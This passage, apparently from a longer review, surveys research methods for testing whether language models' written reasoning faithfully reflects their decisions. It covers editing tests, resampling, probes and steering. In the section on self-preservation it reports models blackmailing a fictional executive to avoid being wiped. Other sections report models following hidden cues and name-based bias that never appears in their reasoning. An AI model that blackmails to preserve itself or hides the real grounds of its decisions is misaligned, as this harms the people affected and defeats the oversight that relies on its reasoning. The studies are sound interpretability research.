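- **Paraphrasing.** A language model that had not seen the question reworded the beginning of the reasoning. A fall in accuracy would mean that the original wording carried useful information that a human reader might miss.
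- **Filler.** Rows of dots replaced the reasoning. A rise in accuracy would mean that the model benefits from the extra computation that a longer text allows, whatever the text contains.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

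Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged and filler did not raise it, so any benefit from the reasoning on these questions seems to have come from its content. The results of the other two tests varied widely by task. Each score in the table is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or altered the text.

| Questions | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
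|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
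| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's reasoning changed its answer in more than 60% of cases on AQuA, but in fewer than 10% on each of the three science sets. These rates did not closely track how much reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, for example, reasoning changed many answers but barely improved accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, the two answers matched more often for larger models and easier problems. The researchers concluded that a less capable model might be the better choice where faithful reasoning matters. These results are now mainly of historical interest because current reasoning models write far longer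 texts and are trained differently.

Zaman and Srivastava later replaced the whole chain of thought with a single "..." and counted the reasoning as faithful if the answer changed. This tests whether an answer depends on the text, whereas the original filler test checked whether extra computation improves accuracy.

### Measuring smaller effects

An edit can make an answer much less likely without changing which answer comes out on top. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, therefore measure the drop in the logarithm of the answer's probability. If $c$ is the original reasoning and $c^{(i)}$ is the reasoning with step $i$ altered, the score of that step is

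$$s_i = \log p(a \mid x, c) - \log p(a \mid x, c^{(i)})$$

where $a$ is the model's original answer. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of that answer from 0.90 to 0.60. The score is log(0.90/0.60), or about 0.41, although the answer is still the most probable one. If the probability falls to 0.09, the score is log(10), or about 2.30. Raising $e$ to the power of the score shows how many times less likely the answer has become: 1.5 times in the first case and 10 times in the second.

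LIFT replaces a reasoning step with an irrelevant fact from the same subject area, written in the style of the original step. The model then rewrites the steps that follow. Swaroop and colleagues also tested two variants, one that keeps the later steps unchanged and one that removes the altered step and everything after it. They applied all three versions to a Qwen3-8B model that they had fine-tuned only on final answers. On the GSM8K word problems, the average scores were 0.58 with the later steps rewritten, 0.43 with them kept, and 3.47 with the altered and later steps removed. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, the scores were only 0.09, 0.07 and 0.15.

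The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of edit. An average score of 0.58 means the edit made the answer about 1.8 times less likely, while 3.47 means about 32 times less likely. Removal gives the higher score partly because it takes out many steps at once, including any that state the answer. LIFT also uses the scores for training, but that doesn't establish whether they measure faithfulness well.

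### Questions the model can answer anyway

The early-answering scores in the table are lowest where the model already does well without reasoning. A model that can add 2 + 3 without written reasoning will answer 5 whatever happens to the reasoning text. The unchanged answer shows that the model's answer did not depend on the text, but the text could still correctly describe how the model adds. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful.

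In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison of answers with and without reasoning on three other model families. Larger Llama 2 models again changed their answers less often. But some weak models also kept their answers, because they favoured one option letter whatever the question. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the share of unchanged answers by how often the model picked the same letter after the options were shuffled.

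The corrected score rose with accuracy, with an R² of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Before the correction, R² was 0.025. Bentham and colleagues concluded that researchers should not measure faithfulness by changes in the answer, since it makes little sense for a model's explanations to become less faithful just because the model gets better at the task.

But part of this correlation comes from the correction, which divides a model's score by how often it picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. A model that knows the answer to a four-option question picks the same letter only if the right option lands there again, which happens a quarter of the time, so the correction multiplies its score by four. The score of a model that always picks the same letter doesn't change. The objection holds even without the correlation, because the test cannot distinguish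 a false explanation from a correct but unnecessary one.

Bentham and colleagues suggested that capable models may store the information in their weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, and use it without writing it down. In that case, deleting a sentence from the prompt removes nothing the model needs. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tried to erase the information from the weights instead:

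1. Have the model write its reasoning, and split the text into sentences.
2. Train a copy of the model to make one of the sentences less likely, changing only weights of a type that earlier research had linked to stored facts.
3. Ask the altered copy the question without letting it write any reasoning.
4. Compare its answer with the original model's answer, also given without reasoning.

The researchers checked that the training had not simply damaged the model. Erasing sentences about ARC Challenge questions from Llama 3 8B lowered the probability of those sentences by 43% on average. The altered copies still gave the same answers to 98.3% of other questions from the set, and their MMLU accuracy was 63.8%, down from 63.9%. In the four small models studied, erasing a key sentence often changed the answer.

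A changed answer is good evidence that the model relied on the information in that sentence. An unchanged answer could mean that the erasure failed, that the model had another way to reach the answer, or that the reasoning was unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower limit on faithfulness. The method works on questions that a model can answer without reasoning, so it largely avoids the easy-question objection. But it tests whether the reasoning matches the knowledge behind a direct answer, not whether the model uses the reasoning text after writing it.

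Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for the same kind of match in the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They ran each question with and without written reasoning and kept the cases where both runs gave the same answer. Then, in the run without reasoning, they removed the features that both runs shared and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

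Removing shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other features had almost no effect. In Qwen3-8B on LogiQA, removing only the shared features caused 96% of the drop caused by removing every feature active in the direct run. The number of shared features was much less informative. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than average to show an above-median effect.

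The effect also varied between layers within each model. It was often largest in the middle-to-late layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B it differed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so a single score for a model depends heavily on which layer the researchers examine. Both runs also contain the question, so the shared features may reflect how the model understood the question rather than anything the written reasoning contributed.

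### Repeated and decorative steps

Long chains of thought often say the same thing twice, and then deleting either sentence has no effect because the other supplies the information. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with this by testing each step under two conditions. They change the numbers in the step slightly, once with the earlier steps intact and once after making small changes to the numbers in those steps too. The step's score averages the two effects on the probability of the original answer:

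$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.40)/2, or 0.205. The first condition alone would give 0.01, making the step look almost useless.

Even with this allowance for repetition, many steps had almost no effect. On MATH, a set of competition problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, meaning an average change of at most half a percentage point. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. In some of them, the model appeared to check its own work. After the researchers altered the earlier numbers, the model sometimes gave the wrong answer despite a correct check.

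The scores seem to identify steps that matter. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when the lower-scoring half of the steps was deleted, but its accuracy fell quickly when the highest-scoring steps were deleted. However, a low score can also mean the model had already worked out the answer, so the easy-question objection applies here too.

Zhao and colleagues' method requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often do not provide. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, devised a test that uses only the model's answers and applied it to 16 models. For each sentence of the reasoning, they checked whether deleting it changed the answer (necessity) and whether the question and that sentence alone were enough to produce the same answer (sufficiency). The table gives some of their results for classifying film reviews as positive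 or negative and for GSM8K.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty distinguish three patterns. In genuine reasoning, writing the steps improves accuracy and individual steps matter. In scaffolding, the steps improve accuracy but no single step is needed, as with Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K, where accuracy was 2% without reasoning and 96% with it. In decoration, the steps neither improve accuracy nor matter individually. They attribute genuine reasoning mainly to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which they say o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1 models received.

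The figures for o4-mini probably don't measure its reasoning. A review is either positive or negative, so guessing would recover the original answer about half the time, but o4-mini recovered it only 1.6% of the time. More likely, the program extracting the answers could not read many of the responses. The study had already had this problem once, when a fault in the program gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73% on news classification. That figure fell to 3.5% after the researchers fixed the fault.

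The near-zero necessity for GPT-5.4 is more believable but less revealing, because the edited prompts still contained the review, and a capable model can classify a short review without the reasoning. Repetition can also make necessity low. If two sentences each state the deciding fact, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so necessity is zero. Basu and Chakraborty are therefore mistaken when they reply to this objection that a necessity of 0.1% would require about 1,000 independent lines of reasoning.

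### Errors that the model repairs

Inserting a mistake creates another ambiguity. If the edited text gives 30% of 50 as 25 and the model continues correctly from 15, it may have read the error and rejected it, but the test counts its unchanged answer as evidence that it ignored the text. Swaroop and colleagues found that low scores typically came from continuations that either ignored the replaced step or corrected it, and the score does not distinguish between them.

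On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B had an average score of 2.05 when the original later steps stayed in place and 1.04 when the model rewrote them. Rewriting seems to have helped it return to its first answer. Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern on the same problems.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step and deletes everything after it, so the model cannot fix the error in writing or copy the right value from a later step. The model could still correct the error internally. Another approach is to use replacement text that the model could plausibly have written, which is less likely to stand out as an error.

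*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by correcting mistakes as well as inserting them. Its tasks use a fixed rule to turn an intermediate structure into a decision. In a chemistry-grading task, for example, the model marks each rubric item as true or false, and the items' weights determine the grade. The researchers corrected the model's rubric if it was wrong and inserted an error if it was right. Either way, exactly one grade follows from the edited rubric.

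The other three tasks used yes-or-no questions for checking a claim, database queries for checking a statement against a table, and traces of a program's variables. Somov and colleagues ran twelve open-weight models with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. They measured how often a model's decision followed from its own structure, and how often it did so both before and after the edit. The second rate was lower by around 18 to 23 percentage points on average on three of the four tasks, and by about 7 points on the table task. Qwen3-235B's predictions matched its own program traces 74% of the time, but matched both the original trace and the edited one only 16% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B had a much smaller drop on the chemistry rubrics, from 70% to 64%.

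A model that ignores a corrected structure cannot be repairing a planted error, because the structure contains none. Yet models generally followed corrections less often than they followed inserted errors. This matters in practice because a doctor who corrects an item on a diagnostic checklist expects the diagnosis to change accordingly. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because the researchers could make corrections only where the model had made a mistake, and those cases may be harder.

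Telling the models to trust the structure above everything else had mixed effects. With Qwen3-8B, the share of cases that passed both checks rose from 52% to 63% on the chemistry rubrics but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Letting the model hand the structure to a program that applied the rule worked far better, usually shrinking the gap to less than 3 points. Somov and colleagues take this as a sign that models often have trouble applying the rule themselves. But with the program available, a model only has to copy the edited structure, so the result doesn't show what the model relies on when it makes the decision itself.

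### Dependence on a text that leaves something out

The first version of the loan example would pass even an ideal editing test, although its text never mentions the postcode. An answer can also depend on the reasoning trivially. If a model copies its answer from the last sentence, the answer depends completely on that sentence, but this doesn't show how the model reached it. Lanham and colleagues noted that the last steps almost always state the final answer, so they did not paraphrase the whole text.

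Methods that examine the model's internals do not remove this difficulty, but they show that an explanation can leave out factors that affect the answer. Wang and colleagues found that some of the shared features with large effects on the answer corresponded to nothing in the written reasoning. Tutek and colleagues found that the reasoning steps whose erasure changed the answer were not the ones people judged plausible as explanations.

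## Tests that resample the reasoning from a chosen sentence

In a resampling test, researchers cut a model's reasoning just before a chosen sentence and let the model write the rest again, many times. Suppose a model refuses a loan and its reasoning includes the sentence "The applicant has changed jobs twice." If another 100 attempts leave that sentence out and refuse the loan just as often as attempts that include it, the sentence probably made little difference. The original reasoning alone can't show this, because it is only one of many chains of thought the model might have written. Editing the sentence may not show it either, because the model may ignore a replacement it would never have written, or make a deleted point again later.

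### Measuring the effect of one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of sentence $i$ as follows:

1. Keep the reasoning up to and including sentence $i$, let the model finish it 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Keep only the sentences before $i$ and let the model finish 100 times from there. It now writes its own replacement for sentence $i$ and everything after it.
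3. Discard the continuations from step 2 whose replacement sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

In step 3, an embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a program computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is close to 1 when the sentences have similar meanings. Bogdan and colleagues counted a replacement as different if the similarity was below 0.8, the median in their data. Step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

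$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ with sentence $S_i$ in place, and $q(a)$ is its probability when the model writes something different in its place. Suppose the bank's model refuses 80% of the time after writing "too heavy" and 50% of the time after writing something else. The sentence's importance is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If the refusal rates were 52% and 50%, it would be about 0.0008. The score doesn't show whether a sentence raises or lowers the refusal rate, so one that lowered it from 50% to 20% would also get 0.22.

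### Plans and second thoughts in mathematics

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They chose ten problems from the MATH set that the model solved in 25% to 75% of attempts, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. Another language model sorted the sentences by function, such as recalling a fact, calculating or making a plan.

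Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt, or went back on an earlier step changed the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. The researchers also interrupted the model after each sentence and forced an answer, much like the early-answering test of Lanham and colleagues. By that measure, calculations mattered most. The results differ because a model that has settled on a method will carry out the calculation in nearly every continuation, but a forced answer is wrong until the calculation has been written out.

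In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily until sentence 13, then rose sharply when the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an answer at that point did not show this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

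A second model, based on Llama 8B, showed the same ranking of sentence types. Bogdan and colleagues also compared resampling with two measures based on attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. Both measures correlated only weakly with the resampling results, at about 0.2.

### Self-preservation in a blackmail scenario

When a model reasons about how to act, rather than about a mathematics problem, a sentence may state a motive as well as a step towards an answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether the stated motive drove the decision, using a scenario that Lynch and colleagues had designed at Anthropic. A model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional consulting firm. The emails reveal that the company will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models threaten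 to expose him, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

The researchers collected 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. With the measure from *Thought Anchors*, every kind of sentence looked about equally important. One explanation is that models often bring a removed idea back later, which hides the effect of removing it.

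Macar and colleagues therefore measured how persistently an idea returns, which they call resilience. They resample from the sentence and look for the closest match to it in the new continuation. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that point, and so on until the idea no longer appears. The resilience score is the number of rounds that the idea survives. They then recalculated importance using only the continuations in which the idea never reappears:

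$$\text{importance}{+}{+}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

where $T_j$ are the sentences of the new continuation, $A'$ its outcome, and $A$ the outcome with the original sentence in place.

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. If two outcomes were each near 50%, this would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points, which is less than the random error in a rate estimated from 100 continuations. Adding such sentences to the reasoning also had almost no effect. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle to say that the affair will come out, scored higher.

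Plans score high partly because of how the measure works. A continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten Kyle will rarely end in a threat, so keeping only those continuations mostly selects cases where the model did something else. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, because it stayed low even though the same selection could have inflated it.

This result shows only that the self-preservation statements had little effect; the models may still have had the motive. The prompt already mentions the wipe and includes an instruction for Alex to consider what the situation means for its ability to pursue its goals. A model could act to avoid the wipe without stating that aim, in which case adding the statement would change nothing. Macar and colleagues describe self-preservation statements as more like post-hoc rationalizations than causes, but they call the result a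 null finding and accept that it does not settle whether the models were trying to preserve themselves.

### Handwritten and resampled edits

The same study compared resampling with the kind of editing earlier researchers had used. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail, and whistleblowing in a similar scenario, by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, suggested an alternative or otherwise interrupted the plan. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from another model or a different run of the same model. For the on-policy edits, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning.

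Off-policy sentences changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects and some eliminated the behaviour entirely. The researchers also checked how the model responded in the text immediately after each inserted sentence, and repeated this check on MATH problems. In the remaining cases in the table, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept to its plan.

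| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect / plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect / plan changed | MATH: no effect / plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

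In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones, but they hardly affected the outcome. The models seem to have returned to their original course later. Macar and colleagues think this happened because unfamiliar text triggers error correction.

Relevance could also explain part of the difference. A resampled sentence such as "However, that's speculative" responds to what the model has just written, whereas a stock expression of doubt could go anywhere. Likely wording alone was not enough to match the effect of resampled sentences, since those an AI agent composed with access to the model's token probabilities still had less effect.

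This result weakens conclusions about how models make open-ended decisions when those conclusions come from handwritten edits. It has less bearing on the editing tests of Lanham and colleagues, which used questions with right answers. On the MATH problems, the model ignored handwritten sentences less often than resampled ones.

### How a cue works its way into the answer

In planted-cue tests, a model often follows a cue that doesn't appear in its reasoning. The model might choose the cued answer at once and then write a justification, or the cue might influence the reasoning as it unfolds. Macar and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by moving reasoning from a prompt with a cue to the same prompt without one.

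They gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model MMLU questions with a cue saying that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They kept 40 problems on which the cue raised the probability of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each problem, they picked one chain of thought that reached the cued answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the cue from the question and had the model continue from the first sentence of that reasoning, then from the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations each time.

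The more of the reasoning they transplanted, the more often the model gave the cued answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. A related post, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* (2025), illustrates this with a 30-sentence text. The model might give the cued answer 10% of the time when given none of the text and 30% of the time when given the first eight sentences.

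The researchers conclude that the cue "nudges" many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. They suggest that a cue might, for example, raise the chance of a sentence that favours the cued answer from 5% to 10%. Over 30 sentences, this would double the expected number of such sentences from 1.5 to 3. The cue also seems to make the model reconsider less often, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with the cue than without it.

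The post also suggests that models may leave the cue out without any tendency to conceal it, because writing that a professor prefers B rarely helps them reach a right answer. It describes informal tests in which other models were asked to find the flaw in the cued reasoning. Even the most capable ones often accepted the reasoning, although they could answer the questions correctly on their own.

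The experiment shows that the transplanted text can push the model towards the cued answer when the cue is absent, as Zaman and Srivastava also found. But the gradual rise is weak evidence about how the cue works. Macar and colleagues selected texts that ended in the cued answer, and any reasoning should make its answer more likely as the model reads more of it.

A follow-up on a personal blog, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* (2026), supports this objection. The blogger gave the same reasoning to two smaller models. One, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek series, chose the cued answer 30% of the time with none of the reasoning and 93% with all of it. Its rate of correct answers rose from 33% to 91% when the blogger gave it correct reasoning that the original model had written without a cue. The blogger also found that the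 original file of 47 problems contained only 38 different questions.

Comparing many texts written with and without the cue, as in the count of "Wait", gives better evidence for nudging. The résumé study makes this kind of comparison in more detail.

### Names on a résumé

Earlier research had found that names suggesting a candidate's ethnicity and gender affect models' hiring decisions, but that the models' reasoning almost never mentions either. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They used eight résumés on which the model's decision varied from run to run, and tested each with four names that suggested a Black or White man or woman.

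For each résumé and name, they collected 500 reasoning texts, or 16,000 in all. They resampled only once from each sentence, then grouped similar sentences and averaged over each group. The effect of a group $C$ is the average change in the probability of a yes when the model writes one of its sentences:

$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\big[\,p(\text{yes} \mid \text{text up to } s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid \text{text up to } s_{i-1})\,\big]$$

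Resampling separates a sentence that changes the decision from one that only reports it. Nearly every text that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no, but writing the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Writing that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the probability of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points. Writing that a candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points on one résumé.

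Decisions differed most between names that suggested Black women and names that suggested White men. Sentences that favoured an interview tended to appear more often with the Black women's names, though the correlation was modest (0.25). In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. That figure may overstate how much the sentences caused, because some, such as "So maybe yes", may largely reflect a decision the model has nearly reached.

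An auditor who reads the model's reasoning about one rejected application could find every sentence reasonable, as in the first version of the loan example, because the model writes the same sentences about other candidates. The auditor can detect the bias only by comparing how often those sentences occur under different names.

### Steps that look important and steps that are

An auditor who has only one text might still hope to see which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models can do this. They measured each step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning for how much a step changes the probability of a given result:

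$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches the final answer it originally gave, given the text so far, $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability once step $a$ is added. Unlike KL divergence, advantage shows whether the step moved the model towards that answer or away from it, and ignores shifts among other answers.

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wondered whether it had made an error in setting up the problem. This had no effect on the probability of its final answer. Later, in a similar-looking sentence, it wondered whether the error was in the coordinates of point A. It was, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%.

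Du and colleagues generated 1,800 solutions to 180 mathematics problems with each of three small Qwen3 models and sampled 50 continuations from every step. They called a step consequential if it durably changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps met this test. They also asked other language models to find these steps by reading. The best one scored about a ninth of the highest score that sampling noise would allow.

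Training the judges on examples helped, but mainly for solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps the trained judges ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with 8–16% in right ones. This may be partly because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the statement of the final answer, which is easy to spot.

People also struggle to tell which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning affects a later one. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people a sentence from a model's reasoning and four earlier sentences, and asked which of the four, if deleted, would make the model write something different. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about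 40% of the time.

But this test did not measure effects on the answer. In one simple multiplication problem, deleting the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed which point the model made next. The researchers generated text at temperature zero, so a slight change in the probabilities could produce a different next sentence, and people may reasonably not count that as dependence.

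In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) called a step important if the model could no longer reach the right answer without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished important steps from removable ones with at most 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A small classifier that read the model's internal activity reached at least 80%. The labels also came from internal signals, which may have favoured the classifier.

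A step can have no measured advantage and still be necessary. For example, resampling just before a model calculates 30% of 50 changes nothing if the model does that calculation in every continuation. The same problem affects another of Du and colleagues' conclusions. When they turned on the smallest model's thinking mode, which makes it write longer reasoning, the share of solutions that were likely to be right from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But the continuations include all the later reasoning, so a model that reliably works out the answer as it writes would give the same result.

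Du and colleagues' test with a planted cue is also ambiguous. They asked the smallest model, in thinking mode, to judge whether the writer of an anecdote had behaved badly. Without the cue, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with only 15% with the cue, which suggests that the cue had largely fixed the answer in advance. However, the cue stays in the prompt each time the reasoning is resampled, so it could instead pull every continuation gradually to the same answer, and then no single step would have a large effect either.

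### Sample sizes and the choice of cases

Resampling takes a lot of computation. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence of the 20 texts in *Thought Anchors* produces about 288,000 in total. Macar and colleagues therefore consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works.

Even these sample sizes are small for measuring single sentences. Du and colleagues calculate that 50 continuations per step can reliably detect only changes of at least about 28 percentage points, and that detecting a 10-point change would take about 392. By the same formula, 100 continuations can detect a change of about 20 points. Averages over categories of sentences are more reliable than the score of any one sentence.

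Du and colleagues reduced the problem by pooling the results from neighbouring steps. When they split their continuations in half, 97–99% of the steps pooling identified in one half replicated in the other, compared with 10–36% for step-by-step comparisons. But pooling works best for sudden changes. In simulations where the probability rose gradually over five steps, the method wrongly attributed the rise to a single step 81% of the time.

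Measures of text similarity add another source of error. A median cut-off treats half of all replacements as different, however alike they are, and cosine similarity can be high for two sentences that differ only by a "not". Some sentences also have few alternatives, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten of the 100 replacements differ from the original.

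Most of the studies also picked cases where the outcome varied between samples, such as mathematics problems that the model solved about half the time or résumés that it sometimes rejected. Resampling needs this variation, but many real decisions vary less. Every sentence would score zero in the second version of the loan example, where the postcode determines the refusal before the model writes anything, and in any text where the model always writes the same decisive argument.

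The tests require the full reasoning text and the ability to restart the model partway through it, so the researchers used only open-weight models, many with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Anthropic does not give users its models' raw reasoning, so outside researchers cannot run these tests on Claude.

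## Measurements of the model's internal state while it reasons

Resampling can't show when a model settled on its answer if every continuation ends the same way, as in the second version of the loan example. Researchers who can run the model themselves can instead try to read the answer from its internal state before the reasoning begins.

For each token, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model will answer yes. Researchers train it on questions where they know the model's final answer, then test it on new ones to see whether the activations contain information about the answer. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers called a direction, to see whether the answer changes.

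### An answer decoded before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used both methods on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their developers had trained these models to follow instructions, but not to write long reasoning. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, and each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at the final colon. For each task, they averaged the activations over the training questions that the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and subtracted:

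$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

The probe scores a new question by how closely its activations $\mathbf{x}$ point in the direction $\mathbf{w}$. Steering adds a multiple of the same direction:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{w}$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards yes and a negative one towards no. The table gives the probe's AUC, which is how often the probe scores a random yes case above a random no case (guessing would give 0.5). The other columns show how often correct answers changed when the researchers removed the reasoning or replaced it with misleading reasoning. Each range covers the five models.

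| Task | Probe AUC | Changed without reasoning | Changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe did worst on logic, where written reasoning helped most. For example, reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logic from 65% to 90% but made almost no difference on anachronisms.

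Every sample from a prompt starts from the same internal state, because randomness enters only when the model draws its first token. A probe at the colon can therefore predict how the model tends to answer a question, but not how one sample will differ from another. An AUC near 1 implies that the answers to most of these questions would vary little between samples, so voting would rarely change them.

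Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than equally strong steering in random directions, for every model and task. Random steering also flipped many answers, levelling off at around half, as guessing between two options would. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where random steering flipped fewer answers than in the others.

When steering flipped the model's answer, the reasoning sometimes contained invented support for the new one. One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without steering, the model gave a true premise and answered correctly, but when steered towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. One steered model wrote that limes were the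 cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

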